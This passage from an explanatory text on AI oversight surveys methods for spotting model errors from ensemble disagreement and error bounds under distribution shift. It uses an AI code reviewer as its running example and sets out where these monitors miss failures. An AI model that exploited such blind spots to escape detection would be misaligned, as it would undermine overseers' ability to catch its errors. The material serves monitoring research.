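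The Detectron tests a whole batch at once, but an overseer usually needs to know which inputs to read. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) address this in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. For each ensemble member, they choose a different arbitrary label and assign it to every unlabelled image. They train one member to label all these images as cats, for example, and another to label them all as trucks, while still training both on the correct labels of the training images.

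An ensemble member trained to label an unlabelled image "cat" learns that label late or not at all if the image shows a familiar dog, because many correctly labelled dogs in the training data contradict it. If the image shows an animal that is missing from the training data, nothing contradicts the label and the member learns it early. Țifrea and colleagues therefore stop training when accuracy on familiar validation images is highest, because by then the members disagree mainly on new kinds of image. Training much longer would make them disagree on familiar images too and cause false alarms.

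One test treated half of a dataset's classes as familiar and the other half as new. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three members trained with enforced diversity separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble of five. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 0.81 and 0.78. On a set of medical images with unseen diseases, the average was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method.

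The method needs a batch that contains some examples of the new kind, so it suits a weekly check better than an immediate warning. Novel inputs also don't always lead to errors. A classifier will be wrong about any disease that is not among its possible answers, but a code reviewer can be right about a change unlike any it has seen.

### From disagreement to a limit on error

A third method estimates how bad the errors could be. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) define the disagreement discrepancy of two models as

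disagreement on new data − disagreement on familiar data

A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the correct rule. So its error on new data equals its error on familiar data plus its disagreement discrepancy with the correct rule. Nobody knows the correct rule on the new data, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, a second model that agrees with the first on familiar data and disagrees with it as much as possible on new data. They then assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the correct rule's:

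error on new data ≤ error on familiar data + critic's discrepancy + allowance for sampling

Suppose a code reviewer is wrong on 5% of past changes, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of past changes and 28% of new ones. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the limit is 30% before the allowance. With 2,000 past changes, 1,000 new ones and 99% confidence, the allowance is about 8 points, which raises the limit to about 38%.

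D-BAT's second model can simply reverse its answers on the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg make this harder for their critic by allowing it only a simple linear rule based on the first model's features or outputs. They argue that if no such rule fits the familiar data while disagreeing substantially with the model on the new data, the model probably works well there.

Across 11 image datasets, the error limit held in 98.9% of cases for models with ordinary training and was 15 percentage points from the true error on average. A rival method that directly estimates accuracy was 7 points off on average, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. The limit held in only 75% of cases when training had deliberately made the model's features similar for familiar and new data. The critic can't use a difference that those features no longer contain, so this is another form of error that all the models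 share.

Two later papers make almost opposite criticisms of how the critic learns. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the losses used by Ginsberg and colleagues and by Rosenfeld and Garg can both miss the largest possible disagreement when there are more than two answers.

Suppose there are five possible answers and a certain kind of input is twice as common in the new data as in the familiar data. If the two datasets have equal weight, the critic should disagree with the first model on this input. But the loss function from Ginsberg and colleagues rewards all four alternatives equally, so it is lowest when the critic gives the first model's answer a probability of 1/3 and each alternative 1/6. The critic's top answer is therefore still the same as the first model's.

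Marchant and colleagues use a loss that lowers the probability of the first model's answer without favoring any particular alternative. It found a larger discrepancy than the old loss in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and data. When they used it in the Detectron on groups of ten heart patients, the AUROC for detecting a change rose from 0.82 to 0.91. The two losses are equivalent when there are only two possible answers, so switching between them doesn't affect the company's choice between "safe" and "unsafe".

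*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) argues that critics often disagree too much. Where familiar and new data overlap, the training objective rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing on similar inputs. *ODD* reduces the reward for disagreement on new inputs that look familiar. For models with ordinary training, this narrowed the gap between the limit and the true error from 15 points to 12, but the limit then held in 93.4% of cases instead of 98.9%. An overseer who mainly fears missing a failure may prefer the original, more pessimistic critic.

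Retraining for every batch takes a lot of computation, and a company may not be allowed to keep sensitive training data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by training the last layer of a network to represent many plausible versions of itself. The method samples these versions and records the largest disagreement between any version and their average, first on familiar data and later on each new batch. To decide whether to raise an alarm, it compares the new result with the stored results from familiar data, so the company doesn't have to keep the data itself.

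On batches of 50, this method detected 99% of changes in the tissue images, 74% in the photographs and 69% in the heart records. The results for the heart records varied widely between runs. The paper's table lists 96%, 83% and 82% for the Detectron. Those figures match the ones Ginsberg and colleagues published for a false alarm rate of 5%, but the new method's threshold was 10%, so the comparison probably favors the new method.

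Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method on hospital records, using models that predicted which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 remained about as accurate in later years, and the method rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on adults up to the age of 52 and then added older patients, accuracy fell and the method raised alarms. An overseer needs to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, because data change constantly and most changes do no harm.

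None of these methods can detect from unlabelled data that the correct answers have changed. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a tighter limit on error under changed conditions, but that limit still includes a term for how well any single rule can fit both the old and the new correct answers. In general, nobody can estimate this term without correct answers for the new data. For example, if the company decides this month that all payment code needs a second approval, a code change that used to be acceptable becomes unacceptable while the code itself looks the same, so disagreement on unlabelled code can't reveal the new rule.

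### Spending labels on the disagreements

The sixth step checks whether the flags find errors more efficiently than random review. The control ensemble flags 100 of the company's 1,000 past changes. Among the 900 that it leaves unflagged, its verdict is wrong on 60 and right on 840. The rewarded ensemble's flags on those 900 changes are as follows:

| | Wrong verdicts flagged | Right verdicts flagged | Reviews per error found |
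|---|---|---|---|
| With constant offsets | 15 of 60 (25%) | 210 of 840 (25%) | 15 |
| Offsets removed | 15 of 60 (25%) | 84 of 840 (10%) | 6.6 |

With the offsets in place, the extra flags are exactly as good as a random sample, which is what manufactured disagreement would produce. Removing the offsets eliminates 126 false alarms and loses none of the flagged errors. The third step comes before the sixth because a company that skipped the third would have thrown away a useful signal.

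The result is imprecise, since 15 errors out of 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 37%. It also covers only past changes, and it doesn't help with the 45 errors that neither ensemble flagged.

The seventh step uses a few new labels to test whether a dissenting member follows a rule that predicts new cases. Experts investigate 20 of this month's changes to which only C objected after the correction for offsets, and find that 8 (40%) are unsafe. Most of C's objections are wrong, but random objections would find problems much less often, because only 60 of the 900 past changes that the control left unflagged (7%) had a wrong verdict.

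The experts notice that all eight unsafe changes removed a check on user input, while only one of the twelve safe ones did. They found this pattern by looking for one, so they need to test it on new cases. They pick 24 more of C's objections, 12 to changes that removed a check and 12 to changes that did not. Ten changes in the first group are unsafe, and one in the second. If removing a check were unrelated to safety, a split at least this strong in the same direction would occur about once in 3,000 tries.

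C has therefore learned something that A and B missed, and its objections to removed checks are worth a person's attention. Its other objections were right in 1 of 12 cases, close to the rate that random review would find. The diversity reward led C to make both kinds of objection, and only the labels showed which kind was informative.

If the team can't easily state a rule, it can test the dissenting member instead. It leaves the member unchanged, records its next disagreements before anyone investigates them, and compares their success rate with that of random review. A rule or member that passes may still be spurious and fail when the code changes again, and the experts who label the cases may have blind spots. A team that tests many members and rules will eventually find one that works by luck, so it needs more fresh cases than a team that tests only one.

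### Removing the instruction to disagree

If a prompt produced the dissent, the builder can remove or reverse the instruction and see whether the verdict persists. Each attempt should start a fresh conversation, because a model that sees its own earlier objection may repeat it for the sake of consistency. Suppose a language model reviews 100 code changes under three instructions:

| Instruction | Changes it objects to |
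|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Argue that the change is unsafe | 62 |
| Argue that the change is safe | 9 |

If the 62 objections include the original 12, the instruction to attack produced the other 50. The seven changes the model objects to every time are the best candidates for informative disagreement, but even those objections may be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake under any instruction.

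The 50 new objections may include real flaws that the model found only because it had to look for them. To check, the builder can give each criticism to a fresh copy of the reviewer that hasn't been told to object. Another copy gets irrelevant text of the same length, to account for verdicts that change because the prompt is longer. If the criticism flips the verdict on 9 of the 50 code changes and the irrelevant text flips it on 2, roughly seven verdicts changed because of what the criticism said. Someone can then run the code to find out whether the criticisms are true.

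Qian made a similar comparison with two open-weight models debating opinion questions. After a run of mildly critical replies, the models endorsed their earlier reasoning less if they had read the other side's argument than if they had read neutral filler. The effect was larger for Qwen3.8-27B. In 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating of its earlier position dropped from complete to partial agreement. Yet the probability of its chosen answer barely changed. A builder who records only the models' answers would miss criticism that weakens the reasons for an answer without changing the answer itself.

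### When weights or correct answers are missing

Many teams buy their reviewers as an online service and can't retrain them. The steps differ in what they require:

| Step | Correct answers | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control ensemble | For training | Yes |
| 2. Added diversity against added member loss | Yes | Only for the control |
| 3. Constant offsets | No | No |
| 4. Dropped members | To measure the loss | No |
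| 5. Disagreement on familiar data, simple version | No | No |
| 5. Models trained to disagree | For the original training data | Yes (Nguyen and colleagues need it only once) |
| 6. Flags against random review | Yes | Only for the control |
| 7. Dissenting rule on new cases | A few | No |
| Removed or reversed instruction | No | No |

Someone who sees only an ensemble's outputs can still subtract offsets, compare familiar with new inputs, and label a few disputed cases. Changing the instruction requires access to the prompt. The main limitation is the lack of a control ensemble. A group of independently built models of similar accuracy can partly replace it, because their disagreement arises without any reward for diversity, but those models also differ in their data and design.

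When the correct answers aren't available, a stronger model's predictions can sometimes replace them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the distance between a reference model's predictions and those of smaller models to estimate where the smaller models were wrong. This can reveal errors that the smaller models share, but not those the reference model also makes.

Some questions have no correct answer, such as how a therapist should understand a case or whether a policy is fair. The offset test and the reversed instruction can still expose manufactured disagreement on these questions, but there is no error for the disagreement to predict. Experts can instead judge whether the evidence supports the dissenting readings as well as the majority's, without knowing which readings came from an instruction to dissent. The set they judge must also include some readings written for a different case.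 If the experts accept those as often as the dissenting readings, the dissent is too vague to count as a second interpretation.
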